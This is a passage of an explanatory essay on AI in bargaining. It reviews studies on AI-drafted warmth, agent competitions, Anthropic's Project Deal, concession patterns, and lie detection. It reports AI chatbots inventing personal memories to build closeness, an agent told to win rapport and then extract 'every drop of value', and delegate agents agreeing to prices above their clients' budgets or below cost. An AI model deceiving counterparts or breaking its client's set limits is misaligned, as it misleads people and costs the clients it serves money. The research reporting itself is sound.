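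In the second study, which used only the personal questions, the researchers also varied what people believed about the partner. Those who thought it was an AI felt less close (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote answers about 8% shorter, regardless of who had written the replies they read. They still grew closer during the exchange. The claim in the paper's subtitle that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human" goes further than the data, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over the real students was inconclusive. The AI label clearly reduced closeness, but it may not have reduced it more for the AI's replies than for the students'.

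Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust, using a trust game at the end, but almost half of the participants sent the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyze. So the students may have felt closer to the AI without being any readier to take a risk on it, which would matter in bargaining. The AI created that closeness by disclosing invented memories and feelings. If Maya's drafter used the same method, it would tell Tom about a summer of rides with her sister that never took place. A drafter can be polite without saying anything false, but to create intimacy honestly it would need facts about Maya's life, which she would have to supply.

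### What warmth earned AI negotiators

The largest body of evidence on warmth in bargaining now comes from negotiations between AI agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then negotiated with one another 180,098 times over things such as a chair, a rental contract and a job. Another AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and attentive to the other side's needs) and for dominance (being assertive about one's own).

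Warm agents earned more than cold ones across all negotiations, and the agents they negotiated with rated themselves more satisfied. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in talks over several issues and created no more joint value. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but reached one less often. Warmth raised earnings by preventing failed negotiations, which is also how the phone call helped Nadler's students.

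MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. Unlike warm agents, it drove other agents away so often that it also did badly at claiming value. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly the other side behaves.

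The competition can't show that warmth caused the better results, because each participant chose how warm to make the agent, and people who thought to write friendly instructions may have written better ones in other respects. It also doesn't show how Tom would react. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) treat it as an open question whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they do to warmth from a person. They also cite conflicting findings about negotiations between people. In one study, communicating warmly led to worse prices, while in another, negotiators who deliberately showed positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions. The findings might differ because the studies measured different outcomes, since a friendly buyer could pay more and still lose fewer deals.

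The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment that is closer to Maya's situation. Researchers pair people in an online negotiation and give some of them chat messages suggested by an AI, in a warm or a dominant style. Because the researchers assign the style, they can separate the effect of the AI's warm wording from the skill of the person who uses it.

### Altered faces and voices

An avatar could supply the visible side of rapport. Software can widen Tom's smile, steady his voice or turn his eyes toward the camera so that he seems to be looking at Maya. Judges in Drolet and Morris's second experiment scored how well two people's postures and gestures matched, how well their facial expressions fitted together and how much interest their faces showed in each other. The scores for interest differed most between face-to-face and telephone pairs (3.72 against 2.28), while the scores for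 how well expressions fitted together hardly differed.

Drolet and Morris only showed faces or hid them, and Kleinert and colleagues used only text, so we can't use either study to predict the effect of a changed face, or to conclude that corrected eye contact would do more for Tom than a better smile. The effect may also depend on timing. A smile that software holds in place may look warm in a photograph but callous while Maya is describing her accident. Software that copied her movements might satisfy all four of the judges' criteria even while Tom was reading his email. Kleinert and colleagues suggest adding avatars and generated voices to future studies of closeness, and they warn that an almost human figure may put people off.

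A useful experiment would have two people negotiate by video for real money and randomly alter one of the faces. It would have to measure both how warm the conversation feels and what the other person reveals and accepts, because the experiments on video and chat found that one can change without the other.

### Whether the feeling has to be real

A critic could call generated rapport counterfeit, because Maya's drafter writes the kind words while Maya feels nothing in particular, and Tom warms to someone who isn't there. The critic is right that this isn't rapport as defined above, which requires two people to pay attention to each other. If Maya is watching television while her drafter chats with Tom, she and Tom don't have rapport, whatever Tom feels.

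It is partly fair to reply that people have always manufactured rapport. Nadler's students phoned each other because they were instructed to, and she compares the call to the tea a rug merchant pours before talking business. The artificial start didn't spoil the result. But both students were listening during the call, and this kind of contact may change the person who makes the effort as well as the one who receives it. Nadler describes an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané in which people overheard someone apparently having a seizure. Those who had chatted with the victim for about a minute beforehand were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't, and responded twice as fast. If chatting with Tom would have made Maya a little more reluctant to cheat him, an AI that writes her small talk removes that protection without Tom being able to tell.

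Suppose the warm messages lead Tom to mention his daughter. If Maya adds the child seat and asks for $62, they share a real gain, whatever either of them feels. If she holds out for $80 instead, she gains $40 and he gains $5. Tom gave her the same information in both cases, but in the second he regrets it.

MIT Sloan reports that "Therapist 2.0", one of the more successful agents in the competition, was instructed to put building rapport above everything else, then use what it had learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Vaccaro and Curhan note that people rarely combine great warmth with great dominance and struggle to keep it up, while an AI agent can stay friendly without giving way to an emotional appeal. If Tom has learned from years of dealing with people that friendly negotiators seldom drive a hard bargain, that lesson will mislead him with an agent like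 this.

So the missing feeling matters to the extent that Tom treats warmth as evidence of how Maya will use what he tells her. When she can't use what he says against him, the missing feeling matters much less. For example, Yang and Nyarko's AI mediator may have been no more sincere than Therapist 2.0, but it entered only after the price was settled.

### The stranger on Saturday

Tom comes to collect the bicycle and thanks Maya for being so kind about his daughter. She doesn't know what he means. If he paid a fair price for a sound bicycle, he has lost little beyond some embarrassment. He has lost more if he skipped the inspection because she seemed considerate. The loss is greater still when the deal begins a longer relationship, as it does for a tenant who chose a landlord for her friendly emails, or an employee who accepted less pay to work for a manager who seemed to care. In Nadler's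 study, students who had talked with their partner expected a future project together to go more smoothly than those who had not (5.40 against 4.53 out of 7), but they had at least spoken to the person they were judging.

Maya may also lose out, because Tom now expects favors that her drafter's tone implied, such as help with the gears next month. He will resent her when she refuses, even though she never knowingly offered them.

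But a surprise on Saturday doesn't always mean that someone was deceived. Maya might be shy or writing in her third language, and have asked the drafter to express goodwill she really feels. When they meet, Tom finds her quieter than her messages, but she still shows him how the seat attaches and gives him her number in case it comes loose. He had misjudged her fluency, which didn't affect the sale, but he was right about how she would treat him. A phone call beforehand would have told him most of this, and the drafter could still have handled the offers.

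## Offers, concessions and who gets the better deal

Tom learns from Maya's prices as well as her words. Suppose she asks $90 for the bicycle, then $74, $66 and $62. Her concessions are $16, $8 and $4, each half the size of the one before. If she keeps halving them, the rest will add up to $4, so her offers seem to converge on $58. But Maya would accept $40, so she could still come down $22.

Tom's mistake is worth money to her. He would pay up to $70, and if he believes the bargaining range starts at $58, an even split looks like $64. He may therefore feel he has done well at $60, even though the real midpoint is $55.

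### Why shrinking concessions work

Tom's inference is reasonable. A seller whose limit is $58 can't keep dropping her price by $16, so small steps are some evidence that she is near her limit. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 participants who bargained over a single amount. Compared with other patterns, shrinking concessions led people to think the other side had less room to move and to make less ambitious counteroffers. In one study, the people who received them also ended up with worse deals.

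*Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study in which MBA students bargained with a bot named Casey over the rent of a flat advertised at $1,500. Casey lowered the rent either in equal steps, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200, or in shrinking steps, to $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. Students responded to the final $1,200 offer with $811 on average after equal steps and $879 after shrinking ones. In another study, people bargaining over a $1,500 used laptop finished at $909 after equal concessions, $975 after concessions that shrank at a moderate pace, and $937 after one huge concession followed by tiny ones.

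A third comparison found a larger gap but is harder to interpret. Job candidates saw a signing bonus offer rise from $20,000 to $23,000, either in three shrinking steps or in a single jump. Those who saw three steps then asked for $23,650 on average, and those who saw one jump asked for $28,161. The groups differed in the number of concessions they saw as well as the pattern, and candidates may simply have expected a recruiter who added $3,000 at once to do it again.

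Few people use shrinking concessions unprompted. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of offers, 40% chose equal steps and 6% chose shrinking ones. Most negotiators don't like to plan their concessions, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Shrinking concessions are therefore probably more informative between people, because someone who hasn't planned them may be conceding less as they near their limit. An AI can easily plan every step. Casey was only following a list of prices, and any delegate could do the same.

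### When the pattern misleads

Suppose Maya's delegate always opens at $90, comes down by $16 and then makes each concession half the size of the last. Its offers will converge on $58 whether her limit is $40 or $57. Tom can learn something about the software from these offers, but not where in that range her limit lies.

If a candid delegate's offers converged on Maya's true limit, it would ask $90, $65 and $52.50, and Tom's AI could work out from those prices that she will take $40. A delegate can keep her limit secret only if its concessions, like its answers to questions about the limit, don't depend on what the limit is. Some delegates' concessions already vary for other reasons. For example, the agents that Pan and colleagues tested conceded in smaller steps when a client stayed in touch, although the limits hadn't changed.

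If Maya shrinks her concessions so that Tom will think she is near her limit, she deceives him without saying anything false. Most negotiators forgive bluffs about limits. The effect was stronger when the last offer came with the words "bottom line", and if Maya added those words, she would be stating her bluff explicitly.

The tactic can also lose her the sale. Suppose Tom's limit is now $55 because he has found a similar bicycle at that price. Any price between $40 and $55 would suit them both, but he sees her offers settling toward $58 and buys the other bicycle. Maya then sells hers to the shop for $40. Because she doesn't know Tom's limit, she can't tell whether her small steps will win her a larger share or end the talks. Most of the studies by Tey and colleagues measured counteroffers, which can't show how often the tactic loses a deal.

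Tom can protect himself by setting a target before he hears any price. Participants who did this didn't lower their ambitions when the concessions shrank. An AI advisor might help by reminding him, when the price is $62, that he had planned to pay $50, although no participant in these studies had an AI advisor.

### Sixty-nine agents in four markets

Project Deal tested how AI agents bargain over real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about goods, prices and bargaining style. The company turned the answers into instructions for each employee's own agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

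Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel and revealed which run was real only after participants had filled in a survey. In the real run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The same belongings therefore went on sale several times, sometimes through a stronger agent and sometimes through a weaker one.

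People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. If the two differences add up, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway.

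Although people were randomly assigned a model, the deals that took place were not random. Anthropic notes that the estimated price effects may be too large if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Fairness ratings for the deals were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

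This is weaker evidence than it seems that people don't notice a worse deal. If seven in ten people preferred their Opus results, a test of 28 people would still fail to detect that preference about half the time. An average fairness rating near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Still, these participants could compare all four markets, while an ordinary client sees only one result.

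### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others asked for lowball offers. Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on whether items sold, what sellers got or what buyers paid. But the estimates are imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more per item on average, and the data are consistent with anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of more than $4. A $3 saving would be larger than the one from having the stronger model.

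Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. The adjustment may have hidden a real effect of aggressive bargaining, since asking for more is a large part of bargaining hard and opening offers strongly predict final prices. Alternatively, the aggressive sellers may have owned more valuable things. The experiment can't separate these explanations because people chose their own instructions.

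In Project Swap, a book-trading experiment of September 2026, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the same people and books appeared under each condition. The results therefore don't depend on who chose which instructions. Ruthless agents had a slight advantage, and stronger models had a much larger one.

Project Swap's books are only partly comparable to the bicycles and ping-pong balls in Project Deal, because in a swap both people can go home with a book they like better, and a ruthless agent has no price to push up. Project Swap is therefore good evidence that toughness adds little when the task is to match people with things they want, but it can't show how much toughness helps an agent get a better price.

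Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their clients, not to how they traded. The same lack of knowledge appeared in Project Deal, where one agent bought a man a snowboard he didn't need because he already owned the exact same one. Anthropic rightly saw the purchase as an uncanny reading of his taste.

### Bargaining against an AI

When only one side uses an agent, the person on the other side may bargain differently. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points over ten rounds, in a game that allows more haggling than the ultimatum game. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, she makes a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses that too, both get nothing. Each new stage cuts the value of the first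 player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

Working backward shows what two purely selfish players would do. At the last stage the first player could demand all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to him. So at the second stage the second player has to offer him 60 points, also worth 36 after one delay. She would keep 40, worth 16 to her. The first player can therefore open by offering her 16, and she has no reason to refuse. Hardly anyone played this way; people's opening offers averaged around 40.

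Twenty-six students played against each other, 26 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 26 played against GPT-5.4 under a rule that its earnings could go to another student as pay. The last group is the closest to a person dealing with someone else's AI delegate.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by students | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
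| Opening offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students accepting an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered an AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, and they were no more generous when a person might receive the AI's earnings. Similarly, in the group bargaining experiment, players labeled AI got smaller opening offers whether or not they might be acting for someone. In Tom and Maya's $30 range, the difference would be about $1.

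Whether the AI's earnings could go to a person did affect how students responded to offers. They refused 18 low offers from the ordinary AI but only three when a person could benefit. Fu and colleagues suggest that students were less willing to refuse when doing so might hurt a person rather than only punish a machine. If so, Maya's delegate would do better to propose a price than to wait for one, at least if Tom remembers that she gets the money.

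The evidence for this is thin, though. Twenty-six people made the decisions in each group, so a few stubborn ones could account for most of the 18 refusals. Fu and colleagues also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, leaving them to infer that the AI's points might go to another student. Many participants said afterwards that the rule hadn't strongly affected their choices.

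GPT-5.4 bargained oddly when playing for itself. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games and rejected about one in six of the students' opening offers. After rejecting one, it nearly always made a counteroffer that was worth less to it than the offer it had refused. On average it asked for about 42 points, which were worth only 17 after the delay. Angry people also give up points this way, and the students in this experiment often did. A delegate that did so would lose its client points to make a protest the client hadn't asked for.

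### Advisor, coach or delegate

People who use an AI can also choose how much of the bargaining to hand over. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues had groups of three trade colored chips, with each color worth a different amount to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played one game with each kind of AI help. The Advisor and the Coach left the decision to the player, while the Delegate acted for the player, who couldn't veto its moves. Players could also take any turn without the AI.

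Zhu and colleagues measured each group's joint gain as a share of the most it could have earned. Groups without AI, in an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, reached 53.7%. Access to the Delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the Coach 2.6 and the Advisor 0.6. If the Delegate had no effect, a gain as large as this would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

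Zhu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People tend to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which feel fair but leave much of the possible gain unused. The Delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that were worth more to the player who received the offer, though the proposer gained slightly less from each on average. About half of the benefit went to players who hadn't used the Delegate to make offers. They scored 22% above the all-human average, while its users scored 12% above. However, players chose whether to use it, so those who didn't may have been better at the game.

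The Advisor was still the most popular choice for another game, and more people wanted no AI (21%) than wanted the Delegate. One person who preferred the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues think people missed the gain because they used this control to edit or ignore the unusual offers that would have earned the most.

That explanation doesn't fully account for the results. Players consulted the Advisor on 55% of their offers and sent its recommendation unchanged 71% of the time, so about 39% of all offers came straight from the AI. The Delegate made 49% of offers. If good AI offers produced the Delegate's 8.4-point gain, the Advisor should have produced much of it too, but it produced almost none. People may have rejected the Advisor's best recommendations. Luck may also have raised the Delegate's result, since its groups did slightly better than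 groups made up entirely of AI agents did in simulation (62.1% against 59.5%).

A different kind of advisor did more for people's results. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people negotiated a rental as the tenant, with an AI as the landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues. Without help, people's payoffs held steady up to three issues and then fell. On utilities, for example, they could miss a deal with a higher combined score. The obvious compromise, in the middle of the list, was for the rent to include every utility except electricity, which gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65. Including all utilities and cleaning gave them 100 and 35, a combined gain of 15 points. Neither side could see the other's points.

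The tool used each of the landlord's offers to estimate which combinations the landlord would probably accept, and showed them to the tenant on a map. It improved the tenants' results without making the landlord's worse. It may have done better than the chip game's Advisor because a map helps people find good offers themselves, without having to trust a recommendation. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The landlord was also an AI, so the tool has not yet been shown to predict what a person would accept.

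### When a delegate loses its client's money

In the chip game, nobody could spend more than they had, which protected players from the worst mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for failures that would hurt a client in a shop. Nine models acted as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Buyers knew the retail price and their client's budget, while sellers knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below wholesale, where the only sensible outcome was no deal.

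Some buyer agents agreed to prices above their budgets. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in between 0.4% and 4.8%. None went over when the budget covered the retail price. Seller agents sometimes sold below cost, most often when a buyer with a low budget pressed them. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost a fifth of the cases with the lowest budget. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are out of date, but an agent can still break a limit that is set only in its instructions.

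A generous budget caused subtler losses. Buyers with more to spend tended to accept any price below their limit, although their instructions told them to get the lowest possible one. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A few buyers paid more than the retail price, usually after the seller asked for their budget, they revealed it, and the seller named a price near it. So if Tom tells his delegate that he can pay $70, he may end up paying close to $70. He would be wiser to give it a target price as well, for the same reason that a target protects people from shrinking concessions.

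Other buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the talks hit the 30-round limit. This would only be tedious for Maya, but Tom's delegate could miss another bicycle in the meantime.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the cost of having the weaker agent. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 sold to weaker buyers, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have paid. When it bought from weaker sellers, it paid 7% to 14% less. The paper describes this as lost earnings, but the percentages measure the fall in price, and a seller with costs to cover loses a larger share of the profit. The average deal in this comparison was worth about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly describe houses. In Project Deal, by contrast, a stronger model helped buyers almost as much as sellers.

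### The size of the gain and its division

Yang and Nyarko's mediator provides the best evidence that an AI can increase the total value of a deal without changing how the parties split it. The rental tool also raised the total, while people still made their own offers. The Advisor in the chip game had almost no effect on the total, and its users had no clear advantage over anyone else.

AI delegates can probably increase the total value of a deal too, by proposing trades that people wouldn't and, in the Osaka game, by reducing failed negotiations. They also affect how that value is divided more than AI in any other role. The client with the better model gets a better price, a person may open lower against a machine, and a careless delegate can give away its client's whole share. No experiment covered here tested how a drafter affects price. Warmer messages seem to preserve gains by preventing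 breakdowns, and a drafter that also suggested the numbers could plan shrinking concessions, which move the price. There is no direct evidence on how avatars affect the total value or its division.

The total value of the deal may matter more to Maya than how well her agent haggles. The difference between the best and worst pairing of agents in Project Deal was about $5 on a typical item. The child seat adds $15 to her deal with Tom, but her agent can offer it only if she has mentioned that she owns one. Taking five minutes to tell the agent what is in her garage would probably earn her more than telling it to be ruthless.

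The advantage of a better model also mostly cancels out when both sides have one. In Project Deal, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which leaves the price between two Opus agents 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. The side with the weaker agent loses out. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large competition between AI agents, told the *Financial Times*, according to 凤凰网, that capable models could give professional bargaining skill to people who lack the time to learn it or the money to hire someone. She added that the same models could widen the gap if the people with the most resources are the main users of the strongest agents.

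## Detecting lies in words an AI has written

Tom wants to know whether he can believe what Maya or her AI tells him about the frame, because a good price is little use to him if it breaks in the spring. He can look for signs of lying in how she behaves, such as a pause before she answers. He can check her claims against facts, for example by looking for a weld. He can also ask questions and compare the answers with one another, or with something he already knows, because a false story is hard to keep consistent. AI intermediaries weaken his ability to read her behavior much more than his ability to check facts.

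### How often people catch a lie

Most of the research is about the first method. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths, mainly because they tended to believe what they heard.

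Suppose that 30 of every 100 statements sellers make about used bicycles are lies, and that Tom is an average judge. He doubts 47% of the 30 lies (about 14) and 39% of the 70 truths (about 27). Of the 41 statements he doubts, 34% are lies, compared with 27% of those he believes. The risk was 30% before he judged anything, so he has learned very little from his impressions.

Tom would be right about 57 of the 100 statements, compared with 70 if he believed everyone. He still might not want to believe everyone, because buying a cracked frame may be worse for him than doubting an honest seller. Being more suspicious of everyone wouldn't help much either. In the studies where people caught more lies, they also doubted more truths, so the studies seem to have differed more in how suspicious people were than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

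### Why people believe each other

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains these results with truth-default theory. He writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that it usually doesn't even occur to them that a statement might be false. He considers this sensible, even though liars will occasionally fool them, because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on listeners assuming so.

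If he is right, the experiments may overstate how well people catch lies, because asking participants whether someone is lying prompts them to suspect it. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that without such a prompt, people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero". Tom expects Maya to bluff about her price, so he is probably on guard for that, but he may never think to doubt a passing remark about the frame.

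Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, also explains why people do slightly better than chance at spotting lies. A few people are such bad liars that they usually give themselves away, while most lie fairly well. If judges could read 8% of people perfectly and had to guess about the rest, they would be right 54% of the time. How honest most people seem has little to do with whether they are telling the truth, since some come across as sincere whatever they say and others seem shifty even when truthful.

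A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people use whatever good evidence they have and otherwise guess based on how common honesty is. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, note that the two theories often predict the same behavior. On either theory, a buyer with no evidence of lying will mostly believe the seller. Making the buyer distrustful may not improve his judgment, since Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people made to distrust the situation became worse at recognizing both lies and truths.

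### What seeing and hearing the liar adds

Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies that compared media directly. People judged whether a speaker was lying about as accurately with a transcript as with sound alone or sound with pictures, with no significant differences between the three. People who saw the speaker without sound did worst. Bond and DePaulo think that people who see only a silent picture fall back on the stereotype of a liar as anxious and tormented, and honest people can look tormented too.

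A liar's effort matters more in text than in person. In *The Motivational Enhancement Effect* (Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, 2005), 74 pairs of students discussed topics such as a recent mistake, either in person or by typed chat. One student in each pair lied about half of the topics. The researchers told some of these students that lying well predicts success in work and friendship. Afterwards the partners learned that they might have heard lies, reviewed the conversation and rated the other student's truthfulness on each topic from 0 to 10.

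Partners gave even the lies an average rating of 6.9, compared with 7.7 for the truths. In person, they rated motivated students' lies significantly lower than their truths. In chat, they rated the two about equally when the student was motivated, and noticed a difference only when the student wasn't. Neither medium was significantly better for detecting lies overall.

Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 pairs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether typed lies succeeded because the liar's face was hidden, because the liar had more time or because the liar could edit. Their separate analysis of the wording suggests that the liars' skill mattered. Motivated liars told more elaborate lies and drew fewer questions from their partners, while unmotivated liars relied more on simple denials. Maya's delegate answered "No, never", a simple denial like those of the unmotivated liars.

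Seeing the other side can also help the liar. *Seeing and Believing* (Schweitzer, Brodt and Croson, 2002) compared negotiations by video and by telephone. It distinguished lies that work better when the liar can watch the listener's reaction from lies that don't depend on watching. For example, Maya might invent a rival offer and press the point only if Tom looks worried. Negotiators told more lies that depend on watching when they used video, but the medium made no difference to the other kind. Counterparts generally trusted liars less than honest negotiators, but they trusted those who told lies that depend on watching on video more.

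This seems to conflict with the finding by Valley and colleagues that sellers were more honest face to face. But Valley's sellers met their buyers in person, and being on camera may not restrain people in the same way. Seeing the other person may also discourage some lies while making others more effective.

### What an AI does to the evidence

An AI drafter removes the pauses, awkward phrasing and changes of tone that might have made Tom suspicious. It may also give a lazy liar the polish that Woodworth and colleagues' motivated liars had to work for, though nobody has tested this in their design. Tom loses some real evidence this way, but also some that could have misled him. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. If Maya is honest but writing in her third language, a drafter could spare her undeserved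 suspicion.

AI makes signs of honesty easier to fake. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, most of the verbal signs that researchers study indicate truthfulness, including the amount of detail in an account. Someone who makes up a story alone has to invent the details and remember them. An AI drafter can invent the café where Maya used to stop and the weather on her last ride, and it still has the earlier messages when Tom asks about those details again.

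An avatar shows Tom a steady face in place of Maya's. He may not lose much, since people judge honesty poorly from faces anyway, but a calm face can keep him from becoming suspicious. In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Van Swol, Braun and Kolb, 2015), people bargained over a sum that only the proposer knew, and recipients were more suspicious when the proposer seemed dishonest. If only Maya uses an avatar, she can also watch Tom's real reactions while he sees none of hers. Given what Schweitzer and colleagues found, that may be the worst arrangement for him.

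The delegate is the hardest case. Suppose Maya tells hers that the frame has never cracked, and it repeats this to Tom. Because the delegate is passing on what it was told, its wording may not differ from that of an honest answer. Even a perfect lie detector would find no lie in the delegate, just as it would find none in a friend whom Maya had misled. If the delegate had the welder's invoice in its files, the evidence would be in those files and not in its messages.

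Comparing answers also becomes less useful. Tom could ask the delegate on two days who last serviced the bicycle. If it is inventing the answer, it may give two different names, and he will know not to rely on either. But if it is working from Maya's false instructions, its answers will agree because they come from the same source.

### Recognizing AI text is a different task

Tom might try to work out whether an AI wrote the message, and be more wary of it if so. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether 4,600 people could tell if profiles from dating, job and holiday rental sites were written by a person or an AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each guess whether they were right made almost no difference.

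But they agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, because they shared rules of thumb, most of which were wrong.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | AI |
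| Talk of family, or "I" and "my" | A person | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues then used these rules to choose AI-written profiles that would seem human. Readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. A drafter could seem human in the same way by mentioning Maya's children and writing "I'm" instead of "I am".

The AI text came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now several generations old. Two of the features that did help identify AI text were nonsense and repetition, which newer models produce much less. The rules of thumb are therefore unlikely to work better now, though readers may have learned new ones since. People in the smart reply experiments could also barely tell when a partner was using AI.

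Even a reliable AI detector wouldn't show Tom whether a seller is lying. An honest seller can have an AI describe a sound bicycle, and a dishonest one can type "the frame is fine" herself. If honest and dishonest sellers use AI equally often, learning that an AI wrote the message shouldn't change his estimate of how likely the seller is to be lying.

### Machine lie detectors

Software that judges truth from wording does somewhat better than people, at least on material like the examples it learned from. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), such programs sometimes beat human judges, but rarely by enough for researchers to stop relying on people.

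von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, built a detector to see what people would do with it. They had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and paid a bonus for lies that convinced a reader. A language model trained on these statements was right 66.9% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the truths.

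If it worked equally well on sellers, it would flag about 24 of Tom's 30 lies and 33 of the 70 truths. Only 42% of the flagged statements would be lies, a little better than the 34% he manages alone. The detector would be more useful when it didn't flag a statement, because only 13% of unflagged statements would be lies. If just 10 statements in 100 were lies, 84% of the flagged statements would be true.

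The researchers then asked 2,040 other people to judge one statement each and paid them 50 pence for being right. Without the detector, only 19% called their statement a lie, although they all knew that half the statements were lies. A second group saw the detector's verdict automatically, and 30% of them called their statement a lie. This group accepted 87% of the detector's "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts.

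People in a third group could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and 31% did. Of the buyers, 58% accused the writer, rising to 85% when the verdict was "lie". Those who didn't buy it made accusations about as often as people with no detector. To check whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, von Schenk and colleagues ran a fourth group in which they withheld the verdict from everyone who asked for it. In that group, 28% of those who asked made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who didn't. That gap could be due to chance, and it is much too small to explain the 58%.

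So a detector seems to make some people feel free to accuse. That isn't always bad, since people who bought it were right 58% of the time and those who hadn't were right 47% of the time. The low accusation rate without a detector may reflect kindness as well as belief, because an accusation could cost the writer a £2 bonus. In a sale, Tom might also hold back for selfish reasons, because an accusation could lose him the bicycle. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people also sometimes wrongly dismiss an AI's accusations.

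A lie detector trained on statements about weekend plans probably wouldn't work on claims about a bicycle for sale. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that detectors that had done well on other data dropped to nearly chance accuracy on arguments in which people defended things they didn't believe. They had probably learned quirks of their original data instead of general signs of lying. Large language models, including the bigger ones, called most of the texts truthful, but asking them to reason step by step made them lean toward calling texts deceptive. Some of the lies were surrounded by accurate facts, which is how a careful seller would hide a crack in a bicycle.

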